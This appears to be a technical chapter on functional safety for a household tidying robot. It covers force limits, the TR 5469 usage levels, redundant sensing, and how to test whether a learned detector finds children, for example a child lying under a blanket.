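The example robot can be compared with the limits on force, pressure and energy in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, *From bits to atoms*, 2026). The 2016 edition permits 140 N of lasting force on the chest and 280 N in a brief impact. At full speed the robot would exceed the 280 N limit, and at 0.4 m/s it would be well below it. But a child lying on the floor has their face at bumper height, which rarely happens to a factory worker. For the face, the specification permits 65 N and gives no higher value for brief impacts. To stay below that, the robot would have to slow to about 0.25 m/s.

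Even that speed may be too high for a child. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from tests of when healthy adults began to feel pain, and the specification gives none for children. Scaling the adult limits down by body weight would be unreliable because children's bodies also differ in build. A child's ribs bend more easily than an adult's, so a blow can injure the lungs without breaking a rib. Small fingers also concentrate force, since the same force on half the contact area produces twice the pressure. A design that fails the adult limits is therefore too dangerous, but meeting them does not show that it is safe for a two-year-old.

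Slowing the robot down doesn't reduce the load on a finger under one of its wheels, which is about 98 N for a 30 kg robot on three wheels. A skirt that reaches almost to the floor could push the hand aside before the wheel rolls onto it, but it would catch on rugs.

These limits also make the robot less useful. At 0.25 m/s it needs more than twice as long to cross a room, and a gripper too weak to hurt a finger can't lift a full laundry basket. Mechanisms that give way on contact partly solve this problem. Sárosi (2025) identified them as a research trend in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a review of 121 studies. None of these measures prevents all harm, since even a gentle push can make a toddler fall against a table edge.

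### Sensors that do not have to recognise people

A conventional sensor responds to contact, distance or movement, so it can't misclassify a child as a blanket, but each type has its own gaps in what it can detect.

| Sensor | What it responds to | What it can miss in a living room |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper switch | Contact | Anything the robot has not touched yet, and a hand below the bumper |
| Laser scanner | Reflected light, usually in one thin horizontal plane | A hand below the plane or a head leaning in above it |
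| Ultrasound | Echoes | Soft fabric, which absorbs sound |
| Radar | Reflected radio waves, often from moving things | A child lying still beside furniture |

Assessors can test such sensors with standard objects. A safety laser scanner is typically certified for the size of object it can detect, its range, its response time and its performance level. The certificate covers the scanner, not the whole robot. The robot's manufacturer still chooses the mounting height, and a certified scanner whose beam crosses the room 15 cm above the floor will miss a child's outstretched hand.

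The tidying robot's scanner also reacts to the blanket that the robot is supposed to pick up. Factories handle a similar problem through muting, which means suspending a protective device under defined conditions, for example while a pallet passes through a light curtain. If the robot mutes its scanner whenever the learned detector reports a blanket, safety depends on the detector again, even though the manufacturer has paid for a certified scanner and may not have listed the detector as a safety component.

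A speed limit avoids this. The robot could drive at 0.6 m/s only while the scanner detects nothing within half a metre, and slow to 0.1 m/s as soon as it detects something. The last 50 cm before each object would take 5 seconds instead of 0.8, so tidying 60 objects would take about four minutes longer. That seems a small delay for a machine that works while the family does something else.

A load limit can do something similar for the arm. A blanket weighs a kilogram or two and a two-year-old about 12 kg, so an arm that stops when its load exceeds 3 kg can't lift a child wrapped in a blanket. The gripper could still close on a hand through the fabric, so its force needs a limit too. The robot could also be moving at full speed when it reaches a hand below the scanner's plane. If the manufacturer wants the robot to stop before touching that hand, the robot needs another sensor or the learned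 detector.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

Older guidance offered little help to a manufacturer who wanted to count a learned detector as a safety measure. According to *AI at work* (2021), ISO/IEC's 2020 overview of trustworthy AI referred developers of safety-critical functions only to classic measures such as light barriers. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), goes further by covering the use of AI in safeguards. It provides no method for using AI in inherently safe design or in information for users. Because it is guidance rather than a standard, a manufacturer can follow it but can't claim conformity with it.

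TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their influence on a safety function. The right-hand column gives illustrative examples for the tidying robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The detector triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but can't make decisions automatically | A model reports that the camera lens may be dirty |
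| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes code for the stop routine |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A model writes code for a fault display |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The detector slows the robot early, so the bumper has to act less often |
| D | Not part of the safety function and, because of segregation, without effect on it | A model on a separate computer sorts socks by colour |

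The second scale, the technology class, grades how well developers can assure the technology. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II they cover only part of the job, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient. Combining the two scales gives the following result:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
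|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards apply | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No suitable set of methods known |
| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply |

One detector can contain parts of different classes. ISO/IEC put the program libraries that run a neural network in Class I, because engineers can review them like other software, and expect the network itself to fall into Class II or III. They also restrict levels A1 to C to models that have finished learning before use, so a family could not teach a robot's safety detector at those levels what their new baby looks like. A model may keep learning in the home only at level D.

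The scheme shows what kind of assurance a design needs, but not how much. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* criticises a draft of the report because its usage levels take no account of the actual risk from the whole system. The published table doesn't account for that risk either. A detector that stops a 3 kg vacuum cleaner and one that stops a 30 kg robot with an arm are both at level A1. A manufacturer therefore still has to derive a performance level from the hazard analysis. ISO/IEC also say that the level of safety a system must achieve doesn't depend on whether it uses AI.

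### Using the detector only for extra caution

At level C, the detector may slow or stop the robot but never allow anything the other safeguards would prevent. When it detects a person three metres away, the robot slows down before the scanner or bumper has to react. The robot behaves as it would without a detector if the detector misses the child under the blanket. ISO/IEC include AI at this level if it clearly reduces risk further and its failure is not critical to reaching an acceptable risk. A manufacturer can check this by repeating the risk assessment with the detector switched off. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the design depends on the detector, even if the documentation says otherwise.

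The software must also ensure that the learned model can only make the robot more cautious. If the model labels an object "blanket", that label must not raise the speed limit, restart a stopped arm or mute the scanner. The main drawback is more false alarms.

The border between levels C and D is less clear than the table suggests. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) present a learned model that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. An independent, conventional system shuts down the fuelling when the gas reaches its flammability limit. They classify the model as level D because it is not part of that shutdown. But the model is meant to help operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, so it would change how often the safety system has to act. ISO/IEC give that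 effect as an example of level C. The classification matters because level C rules out learning during use and adds requirements for Class II models.

A home robot also lacks an advantage of the hydrogen system, where the learned model and the conventional shutdown can read the same gas sensors and a fixed threshold is enough to decide when to stop. Flehmig and colleagues point out that a conventional controller might not handle unstructured data such as images reliably.

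### Supervision and a second channel

ISO/IEC consider it better to build a system that stays safe when the AI fails than only to improve the AI. They describe three architectures, which developers can use separately or together:

- **Backup:** a function without AI, such as cutting the power, takes over when the system detects an unsafe condition.
- **Supervision:** a separate function keeps the AI's commands within safe limits.
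- **Redundancy:** several models or channels produce outputs, which the system compares or combines.

A backup helps only if something detects the danger, and a run-time monitor may miss a confident wrong answer. Supervision doesn't have this weakness if its limits don't depend on the detector. For example, under the rule that the robot creeps whenever its scanner picks up an object, the supervisor limits the speed to 0.1 m/s even if the learned software commands 0.6 m/s. ISO/IEC warn that simple limits can be so restrictive that the AI merely behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. They also note that limiting commands is often not enough for moving machines, because a machine takes time to respond to a new command. The supervisor therefore has to intervene while the robot can still slow down in time.

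Redundant channels need to differ because similar detectors often miss the same child. ISO/IEC list ways to make them differ, including separate teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and types of sensor. A different type of sensor is probably the most useful for detecting the child under the blanket. Two teams can both forget to photograph half-covered children for their training data, whereas a heat sensor doesn't depend on photographs.

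Suppose the manufacturer adds a heat camera with a fixed temperature threshold, and the robot stops if either channel detects a person. The learned detector misses one in 50 half-covered children, and the heat camera misses one in 20. If the misses are independent, both channels miss one child in 1,000. But if one in 200 of these children lies under a quilt thick enough to hide both shape and heat, both channels miss at least one in 200. The heat camera still reduces misses by up to a factor of four, but independent misses would have given a factor of 20.

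The heat camera also adds false alarms, because cats, radiators and freshly dried laundry are warm. If the learned detector causes a needless stop on 1% of approaches and the heat camera on 5%, the robot stops needlessly on about 6%. To protect people, the robot must still stop when either channel detects a person. Requiring both to agree would remove most of the needless stops, but the robot would then miss a child whenever either channel did, or about one half-covered child in 14 if the misses are independent.

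ISO/IEC don't specify how to measure whether two models differ enough. They suggest verification, validation and simulation as evidence that redundant networks don't fail from a common cause. For the example robot, the simulation would have to reproduce how a quilt affects both the heat image and the colour image.

### Relying on the detector to stop the robot

The greatest dependence is at level A1, where a miss means that the robot doesn't stop unless another safeguard happens to act. ISO/IEC don't rule this out. Their robotics example is a platform that carries materials around a warehouse and uses a neural network for its protective stop:

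1. Cameras around the platform take pictures.
2. A neural network estimates the distance to each point in them.
3. Conventional software turns the distances into a 3D view and checks whether anything is too close.
4. If so, the software stops the motor.

The network is the only learned part of the safety system, and the example assumes that the navigation and communication software can't interfere with it. Because the network measures distance and doesn't recognise people, it would treat a child under a blanket like any other obstacle. This suits a transport platform, but the tidying robot has to approach blankets, so its detector has the harder task of telling whether a child is under one.

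ISO/IEC place the network in Class II because developers can name methods for each property it needs. To show that its performance can be verified, for instance, developers define what counts as a correct output, relate it to the existing standards for safety sensors, and decide in advance how much test data is enough. The example gives no error rates or amounts of data, so a manufacturer could follow it closely and still be unable to show that the detector meets a performance level.

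Relying on the detector lets the robot work at full speed near objects and stop before touching a hand that the scanner can't see, but the manufacturer then has to run all the test encounters calculated for the target. Creeping near objects is a much less burdensome way to avoid collisions. It would be hard to justify level A1 in this robot just to save four minutes of tidying.

### The Chalmers and RISE prototype

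*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) applies existing standards to an AI safety function. For this bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, supervised jointly with the Swedish research institute RISE, the students designed a camera system for a gate to a dangerous rotating machine. When the system recognises an authorised person's face, it unlocks the gate and switches the machine to a low-energy mode. The students followed ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1, and borrowed methods for managing data and structuring the safety argument from ISO 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

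Their architecture separates recognition from the decision to unlock. A neural network estimates who is in the picture, and separate control logic opens the gate only if the network's confidence is at least 95% and the person is on the authorised list. Otherwise the gate stays locked, and the design requires it to stay locked if the system fails. The students trained and tested the network on 1,800 images of three people and of backgrounds and objects. An early version was 76% to 96% accurate, depending on how they prepared the images, and the later version reached about 97% at best.

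Those results provide little evidence about strangers, who are the main danger at such a gate. The "unknown" class had 300 images of things such as background, objects and noise, and only about 30 of them were in the test set. Even if the network made no errors on 30 independent images, that would show with 95% confidence only that the false acceptance rate is below about 10%, whereas the students' target was 1%. The separate logic doesn't solve this problem, because if the network is 96% confident that a stranger is an authorised person, the logic unlocks the gate as designed. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson note that their type of network has to choose among known classes and may classify someone it has never seen with high confidence.

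The students assigned level c to the identification function, although their initial risk assessment called for level d or e. Level c was a target they did not demonstrate, because hardware was outside the project's scope. They conclude that the machinery standards need interpretation and extra measures before developers can apply them to AI, and that the automotive standard is useful for organising the work. Their system has no redundancy, fault diagnostics or independent monitoring, and they call it "a conceptual demonstration rather than a certifiable safety product".

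The locked default is still worth copying. A tidying robot could leave an object alone unless it has positive evidence that touching it is safe. However, the gate would open only about ten times a year, so a wrong refusal would cause little trouble. The robot has to decide about every object it might pick up, and a family would soon tire of a robot that refused half of them.

### The successor to TR 5469

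ISO/IEC are turning the report into a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which unlike the report will contain requirements. Part 1 sets these requirements. ISO/IEC define its scope to include AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. BSI describe it as applying to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

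ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project page, and in October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft. A manufacturer with a product due in 2027 can't count on a finished text. Part 1 will not replace ISO 13849-1, because ISO/IEC intend it to be used with the applicable functional safety standards.

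### Knives, medicine and hot liquids

Conventional engineers would keep learned models out of the safety function, and for collisions they are largely right. Low speed, a weak gripper, a padded front and a scanner reduce the harm the robot's body can do to a child, and none of these measures depends on recognizing that the object is a child.

Limits on speed and contact force are not enough when harm depends on what an object is, because the force limits assume a blunt surface. A padded bumper that presses with 5 N on 1 cm² of skin does no harm, but the same force through a knife tip of 0.1 mm² produces a thousand times the pressure. A robot carrying a knife past a toddler can therefore stay within every speed and force limit and still cause a serious cut.

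Medicine can harm a child without the robot exerting any force. Suppose a grandparent drops a heart tablet on the carpet, the detector identifies it as a small toy, and the robot puts it in the toy box, where a child finds it. The scanner, bumper and load limit all worked, but none of them measures anything that distinguishes a tablet from a toy.

A temperature sensor in the gripper can detect some hot liquids without a learned model. It can catch the pan of hot oil, but it would miss scalding tea in a well-insulated mug because the mug is cool on the outside.

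Feng and colleagues argue for checking a robot's planned actions against physical constraints, because a harmless-sounding instruction can still lead to a dangerous movement. They also want to keep checks on meaning and context. Physical checks alone would miss the tablet error, because the movement that puts the tablet in the toy box is physically harmless.

The manufacturer can limit which objects the robot picks up without relying on learned recognition. For example, parents could attach electronic tags to toys, and the robot could pick up only tagged objects. An untagged tablet would stay on the carpet, where it would be no more dangerous than in a home without a robot. But parents would have to tag every toy, and the robot would no longer pick up untagged items such as socks.

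Without tags, the detector has to decide which objects are harmless. A wrong decision immediately increases the risk, so the decision is by definition a safety function. Under TR 5469, the detector is then at level A1, even if the robot's collision protection uses no learning. A manufacturer who can't produce the evidence for that level has to give up part of the task. For a robot that tidies floors, this means leaving small loose objects where they are.

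## Testing whether the robot detects people and objects

A manufacturer who relies on sensors to protect people has to test what they detect. Machinery standards mostly specify test pieces for this, objects of fixed size and surface that stand in for a person or body part. A test piece works well for a laser scanner but poorly for a learned detector. The standard for robot mowers illustrates the difference, because it covers contact, boundaries and sensors that work at a distance.

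### The test methods for ISO 13482

ISO/TR 23482-1, published in 2020, collects test methods for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. The tester uses a complete, fully charged robot, under worst-case operating conditions where these apply, and replaces people with dummies wherever possible. Several of the methods concern sensing:

- how well protective sensors work once they are part of the robot
- how far from an obstacle on the ground the robot makes a protective stop
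- where and how much it slows down for an obstacle
- whether it stops before a step up or a drop
- whether it identifies objects correctly.

The last of these, the identification test, belongs to the clause on autonomous decisions and comes closest to testing a learned detector. It takes up less than a page, compared with about twelve for the tests of stability during travel. The stability tests also have a separate clause with pass criteria, which the identification test lacks. The manufacturer has to decide which objects to show the robot and how often.

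ISO advises users to apply the methods with care. Few laboratories had tried them before publication, and no group of laboratories had formally tested the same robot to see whether their results agreed.

ISO lets testers disable functions for a test, and gives the example of disconnecting the obstacle sensor before a collision test. A manufacturer can likewise disconnect the tidying robot's learned detector and drive the robot into a measuring device to find out how hard it would hit a person the detector had missed.

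### Test pieces for laser scanners and stereo cameras

IEC 61496-3 covers safety laser scanners. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe its test pieces as cylinders and cones that represent whole bodies, lower limbs or other body parts. The pieces come in three surfaces. The black surface reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers, and the white one reflects 80% to 90%. The third is retro-reflective, which means it sends light straight back to its source, like the strips on a safety vest.

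These pieces work because a scanner sends out light and measures what returns. At the same distance, white cloth that reflects 80% returns about 44 times as much light as the black material. A scanner that detects the black piece at the edge of its range should therefore also detect a paler or larger object there, or the same piece closer up, so one hard test covers many easier cases. Engineers can list the exceptions, such as polished metal that reflects the light sideways, and test them separately.

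IEC's specification for stereo cameras, which measure distance by comparing images from two viewpoints, uses similar shapes:

| Body part | Test piece |
|---|---|
| Finger | Cylinder, 14 mm in diameter |
| Hand | Cone that widens from 20 mm to 40 mm over a length of 160 mm |
| Arm | Cone that widens from 40 mm to 55 mm over 180 mm, then a cylinder, 440 mm long in total |
| Leg | Cone that widens from 50 mm to 117 mm over 1 m |
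| Whole body | Sphere of up to 200 mm on a thin rod |

The tester places the piece at the shortest, middle and longest distance, each time in the centre and in a corner of the image. At each of the six positions, the tester tries black, white, grey and retro-reflective surfaces against a grey background, which makes 24 combinations. The grey piece is the hardest to see, and IEC includes it to guard against camouflage. The camera has to detect the piece when it is still and when it is moving at up to 1.6 m/s. The camera passes if it responds for as long as the piece is present and switches off its safety outputs, which stops the machine.

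Further tests cover heat, cold, condensation, vibration and electrical interference. The camera must work normally between 100 and 1,500 lux, and must not fail dangerously in complete darkness or direct sunlight. Another test uses a repeating background pattern, such as stripes, because a stereo camera can match a stripe in one image with the wrong stripe in the other and miscalculate the distance.

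IEC's working group still had doubts about these cameras, even though they only have to measure where something is. It recommended an independent expert review and considered the cameras unsuitable for safety if the review could not establish a high level of confidence.

### Test pieces the size of a child

The 200 mm sphere represents the thickness of a body, but small children are thinner. Memmesheimer and colleagues found that existing test pieces represented adults' legs but not children, so they built their own for a litter-collecting robot in a park. Their test piece for a standing five-year-old is 1 m tall and 120 mm thick at the torso, and tapers to 45 mm at the ground. The one for a squatting child is a cylinder 500 mm high and 300 mm across. They covered both in denim or in molleton, a cloth that reflects little light. A camera that its maker rates for objects of 200 mm or more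 could pass the whole-body test without having to detect the standing child.

They also made a hiking pole 2 cm thick, because someone could fall if the robot knocked their pole away, and a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick to represent the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's depth camera detected the pieces in most trials but missed the grill leg in at least one. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not give the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate a miss rate. Only the bumper, not the camera, was part of a safety function. They tested the bumper separately by driving the robot into force-measuring devices at 0.3 m/s.

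### Declaring what a sensor can detect

IEC/TS 62998-1 covers sensors for which the product standards lack necessary provisions. Unlike the stereo specification, it includes sensors that protect people by classifying objects. In outline, a sensor maker using it has to:

1. determine the performance class the sensor needs, which corresponds to a performance level
2. state the classes of object the sensor detects and their physical properties
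3. state the zone in which it detects them and the environmental conditions in which it does so reliably
4. verify and validate these statements through analysis and tests, with suitable test pieces and a test plan
5. pass the limits on to whoever builds the sensor into a machine.

IEC adds an annex on children's properties and behaviour, including the sizes of their body parts. A supplementary part from 2023, IEC TS 62998-3, gives guidance on choosing representative physical properties for each sensor technology, so that test results are comparable. It also covers how surrounding objects interfere with detection, which is relevant to a child lying among cushions.

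Of the sensor standards, this one fits a learned detector best. The manufacturer of the tidying robot could declare "children lying on the floor and up to 90% covered by textiles" as an object class and then show that the detector finds them. The second step is harder for a learned detector than for a scanner. A few physical properties, such as size and reflectance, describe a class of object well enough to build a test piece for a scanner, but nobody knows all the properties that determine whether a learned model detects a foot beside a blanket. The colour of a sock could matter, or a pattern on the rug that resembles toes.

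### What the robot mower tests measure

The European standard for robot mowers, EN 50636-2-107, follows IEC 60335-2-107 closely. SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition of an amendment to the European standard, contains several of the tests.

In the foot probe test, the tester pushes an artificial foot towards the blade from every side of the mower. The foot starts level, at any height, and then tilts up to 15° forwards or backwards. The tester keeps pushing until the force reaches 20 N, the housing lifts or moves, or the foot reaches the path of the blade. This shows whether the housing keeps the foot away from the blade, which doesn't require a sensor to recognise anything.

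Even here, the committees had to keep adding probe shapes. IEC (2017) introduced a probe for a standing child's foot, and CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (2020), an earlier amendment from the European committee for electrical standards, includes a test for a kneeling child's foot. A gap under a housing has only a few dimensions, so a few probes can cover most of the ways a foot might enter it.

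The mower must also have obstruction sensors, which may be purely mechanical. For this test, the tester places the mower on a level surface and makes it collide with a force-measuring device. SIST sets these limits:

- The mower's kinetic energy on impact may not exceed 5 J.
- The force may not exceed 260 N in the first half second, or 130 N after that.
- The wheels must stop driving the mower forward within *t* = *D*/*v*, where *D* is the distance from the mower's front edge to the blade's path and *v* is its speed.
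- The mower must then back off in another direction. If the sensor is still pressed after 3 seconds, the blade must stop.

The formula keeps the blade from reaching the obstacle. If *D* is 15 cm and the mower travels at 0.3 m/s, the drive has to stop within half a second. Even at full speed until then, the mower would cover only the 15 cm between its front edge and the blade.

At full speed, the tidying robot would have 5.4 J of kinetic energy, slightly over the limit. With 3 cm of padding, it would also exceed the 260 N force limit unless it slowed to about 0.5 m/s. That force limit is four times the 65 N that ISO/TS 15066 permits on the face, so a machine can pass the mower test and still hurt a child whose face is at bumper height.

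### A cylinder for the mower's camera

A mower may also use a sensor that works at a distance, such as a camera, to slow down before it hits something. If the mower relies on that sensor to keep its impacts within the force limit, the sensor has to respond to a rigid, non-metallic cylinder, 7 cm in diameter and 40 cm high, standing upright on the ground. The cylinder must be the same colour as the background and the same temperature as the surrounding air.

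This is a well-designed test for conventional sensors. It rules out sensors that respond only to metal, to body heat or to an obvious difference in colour. A distance sensor that detects the cylinder will probably also detect a standing child's leg.

The cylinder's 40 cm height is a weakness because a sensor could detect the cylinder but miss something much lower, such as a crawling child's hand or a hedgehog.

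The test also applies only when the manufacturer relies on the sensor to meet the force limit. If a mower is light and slow enough to meet the limit without its camera, the camera doesn't have to pass, even if the manufacturer advertises it as protection for pets. Two mowers with similar cameras may therefore both meet the standard when only one camera had to pass the test, and a buyer can't tell which one from compliance alone.

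The rules on the mower's working area have a similar gap. If the mower loses a signal that it needs to recognise the lawn, it may move at most another metre and its blade must stop within 5 seconds. The tester also introduces faults into the electronics one at a time. These tests suit a mower that follows a buried wire, because a cut wire produces no signal. Neither test would detect a camera mistaking a green sandpit cover for grass, because the camera still sends a signal and the electronics have no fault. A general rule forbids the mower from crossing its boundary by more than its own length, but testing that rule would reveal the error only if the test lawn had such a cover beside it.

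### Vacuum cleaners and UL 3300

*Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (IEC 62849, 2025) gives separate test methods for indoor household robots that move on wheels or tracks. The tests cover features such as mobility and navigation. The standard sets no safety requirements or minimum scores, so a robot vacuum cleaner can be tested correctly and still perform badly. A manufacturer could start from the navigation tests, but would have to add people to them and set pass criteria.

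The safety standard UL 3300 divides robots into classes by height and mass, and each class has its own speed limits and requirements for detecting and avoiding objects, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*. A robot's arm must not trap anyone, and lights or sounds must signal when a person or object is in its operating area. The robot must also respond appropriately when a child or another vulnerable person does something unexpected. In the current edition, UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), these requirements supplement the standard for the product's non-robotic functions.

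Height and mass are sensible criteria for limiting the severity of a collision, but they have little to do with how hard it is to recognise a person. A child under a blanket is about as hard for a 3 kg robot to recognise as for a 30 kg one. The requirement about unexpected behaviour is more relevant to detection. For the tidying robot, a manufacturer could test this with a child-sized dummy that pulls at the arm, leans on the robot or rolls into its path from behind a sofa.

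### Why a learned detector can pass and still miss people

Suppose a laboratory tests the tidying robot's detector with the mower cylinder. A detector that has learned only to recognise people should report nothing, because a cylinder isn't a person, so it would fail the test even if it recognised every child. The manufacturer could then add a thousand pictures of cylinders to the training data, labelled "person", and pass the next test. Passing wouldn't show that the detector recognises children, and the added pictures might make the robot stop for table legs.

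A more lifelike test piece solves the first problem but not the second. A child-sized doll resembles a child, but if a laboratory always uses the same doll, manufacturers can easily train their robots to detect that particular doll. This hardly matters with a scanner, because adjusting one until it detects a dark cylinder makes it more sensitive to dark objects in general.

Test scenes have no reliable order from easy to hard for a learned detector. A scanner that detects a small dark object will normally detect a large pale one at the same distance, but a learned detector that finds a child under a grey blanket in dim light may miss a child under a striped blanket in daylight, although most people would call the second scene easier. Testers therefore can't rely on one worst case to cover the rest.

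The park robot's results with litter are a useful example because litter can be scattered and counted without endangering anyone. Memmesheimer and colleagues scattered known numbers of items, mainly cigarette ends and bottle caps, and counted what the robot collected. On synthetic grass it missed seven items in each of two runs. Most were things such as rubber bands and cable ties, which were unlike the litter it was meant to recognise. In a real park, it missed litter near people because it avoided them, and it couldn't suck up some bottle caps stuck in the grass. It then collected all 15 items on a patch of gravel. Four runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how strongly the result depends on what testers put on the ground.

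The robot's own records were not a reliable count of what it had collected. In one 41-minute run they listed 219 collected items, while the team's evaluation covered 23. Most of the difference was litter that was already in the park, but the software had also counted some rotten leaves as cigarette ends. A manufacturer who relied on the detector's output to establish what was present would miss such errors.

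### Dividing the operating conditions into cells

If no single scene can represent the rest, the manufacturer needs a plan for choosing many. One practical plan is to list the factors that describe an encounter and divide each into a few values. The list should come from the hazard analysis, including its triggering conditions. For the tidying robot, it might contain six postures, five coverings, four kinds of lighting, five floors, five groups of people and four directions of approach. Each combination of values is a cell, so this list produces 6 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 12,000 cells.

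Some cells are impossible, such as an infant standing upright, but thousands remain. Testing each cell with 300 encounters is enough to find a detector that misses 1% of people in that cell, and at that rate the full plan would need 3.6 million encounters.

Testers of ordinary software reduce the number of combinations they must test by covering every pair of values at least once. Here that takes at least 30 scenes, because each of the six postures must appear with each of the five coverings. Covering every group of three values takes at least 150. With relatively few scenes, either method can find simple weaknesses, such as a detector that fails whenever someone is lying down under a blanket. But a toddler lying under a blanket on a patterned rug in dim light combines five factors, and a plan that covers only pairs or groups of three may never include that scene.

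The manufacturer can combine the two approaches by using a small set of scenes to cover all pairs and collecting hundreds or thousands of encounters for each cell that the hazard analysis rates as most dangerous. Recordings from ordinary homes should fill the common cells. Staged scenes are better for the rare ones, because waiting for a child to crawl under a blanket at dusk would take weeks per recording.

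An average over all cells is misleading unless the manufacturer weights each cell by how often it occurs in real homes. The manufacturer should therefore report results for each cell and mark the empty ones. Nobody knows how the detector behaves in an empty cell, unlike in a cell with 300 encounters and no misses.

### Comparing children with adults

A robot that detects adults well but children badly could still have a good overall score. Suppose a test contains 5,400 encounters with adults and 600 with children. The detector misses 27 adults (0.5%) and 15 children (2.5%). The overall miss rate is 0.7%, although the detector misses children five times as often as adults.

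Children are likely to be somewhat harder to detect than adults. At the same distance, a child 1 m tall fills only about a third as many pixels as an adult of 1.75 m with similar proportions. Children also spend more time on the floor and behind furniture. If the training data contain fewer children than adults, children will be harder still to detect.

To find the cause, the manufacturer has to compare people in the same cells. If the children in the test are lying down and the adults are standing, the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of posture. Recording an adult and a child in the same posture, under the same blanket and in the same light separates the two effects. The remedy may also differ, since more pictures of children could help with the effect of size, and more pictures of people lying down could help with the effect of posture.

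The same comparison makes sense for any group the detector may have learned less about, such as people in wheelchairs, people with dark skin in dim rooms, or people whose clothing hides the outline of their body. Testers need to recruit people from small groups deliberately. A trial in 100 randomly chosen homes might include one or two wheelchair users, and even perfect results with them would be little evidence that the robot reliably detects other wheelchair users.

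### Real children, dummies and simulations

The most convincing test would put a real child in front of the moving robot, but nobody should run that test. The manufacturer can instead divide it into two parts.

In the first part, an adult pushes a trolley that carries the robot's camera past a real child at the correct height and speed. The trolley has no motors or arm, and the adult stops it well before it reaches the child. For the last stretch, the adult moves the child away and records a dummy in the same place. The software processes the images as if it were driving, which shows whether it would have given a stop command in time.

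In the second part, the complete robot drives towards a dummy. This can reveal problems that a test of the model alone would miss, such as motion blur when the robot crosses the edge of a rug, an arm that blocks the camera, or tracking software that discards a correct detection.

The dummy has to be similar enough to a child for the detector to treat them alike. A learned detector may classify a stiff dummy with painted hair as a toy, or recognise it more easily than a child because it never curls up. The manufacturer can check this by using the trolley to record both in the same scenes. If the detector reports the dummy more often than the child, the runs with the complete robot will overstate its safety.

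Simulation can produce far more scenes than either method. IEC/TS 62998-1 requires makers who use simulation models to follow its annex on generating and using them, which includes requirements for verifying the models. A learned detector has to have the same miss rate in simulation as in reality and also fail in the same scenes.

Suppose the manufacturer stages 200 scenes and rebuilds each one in simulation. The detector misses the child in 20 of the real scenes and 20 of the simulated ones, so the miss rate is 10% in both. But suppose only six of the 20 scenes with a real miss also have a simulated one, when two would be expected by chance. The simulation is still useful for suggesting scenes to stage, because a scene with a simulated miss is more likely than a random scene to have a real one. However, the manufacturer still needs real encounters to calculate a miss rate.

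### Scenes the manufacturer has never seen

A manufacturer should set aside whole homes for the final test and keep all the people, textiles and dummies in them out of the training data. If a team instead records 1,000 images in one living room and randomly sets aside half, the test images will show the same child, blanket and rug as the training images, and the detector can do well by recognising the blanket rather than the child.

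An independent laboratory could go further and keep its own secret collection of scenes. It would publish the cell definitions and pass criteria, so that manufacturers know what the robot has to do, but it would keep the scenes private and have to replace them after use. This is more expensive than owning a set of cylinders, and two laboratories with different blankets may reach different results for the same robot. Standards committees value tests that anyone can repeat, and keeping the scenes secret makes a test less repeatable.

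A laboratory should also record the exact software version, because an update to a learned detector may cause it to miss some people it previously detected, even if it now detects others it used to miss. Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record versions systematically over their three years of trials, which limits how exactly others can reproduce the results.

### One cell for the tidying robot

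The example plan below tests whether the detector finds the child under the blanket. It assumes that the detector must miss fewer than one in a thousand such children, the limit from the target calculation. Showing that the detector meets this limit takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Person | Two-year-old, 80 to 95 cm tall |
| Posture and covering | Lying on the side or stomach, 70% to 90% covered by a blanket, with a foot or some hair visible |
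| Lighting | 20 to 50 lux from a single lamp |
| Floor | Rug or carpet with a pattern |
| Approach | From 2 m away at 0.6 m/s, towards the feet, head or side |
| Trolley recordings | Three in each of 1,200 homes that the developers have never seen, with the family's own blankets |
| Runs with the complete robot | 300 with a dummy, in rebuilt living rooms |
| Pass criterion for recordings | A stop command at least 20 cm before the child, every time |
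| Pass criterion for complete runs | The robot stops without touching the dummy, every time |
| Matching cell without a child | The same blankets over cushions, toys or nothing |

The 3,600 recordings are equivalent to about 3,000 independent ones if the correlation between recordings in the same home is 0.1. A team visiting four homes a day would need 300 working days, but each approach takes only a few seconds, so the same visit can also provide recordings for many other cells. The lighting is dimmer than the 100 lux at which IEC requires stereo cameras to work normally. Many families have only one lamp on in the evening, when the robot may well be tidying up.

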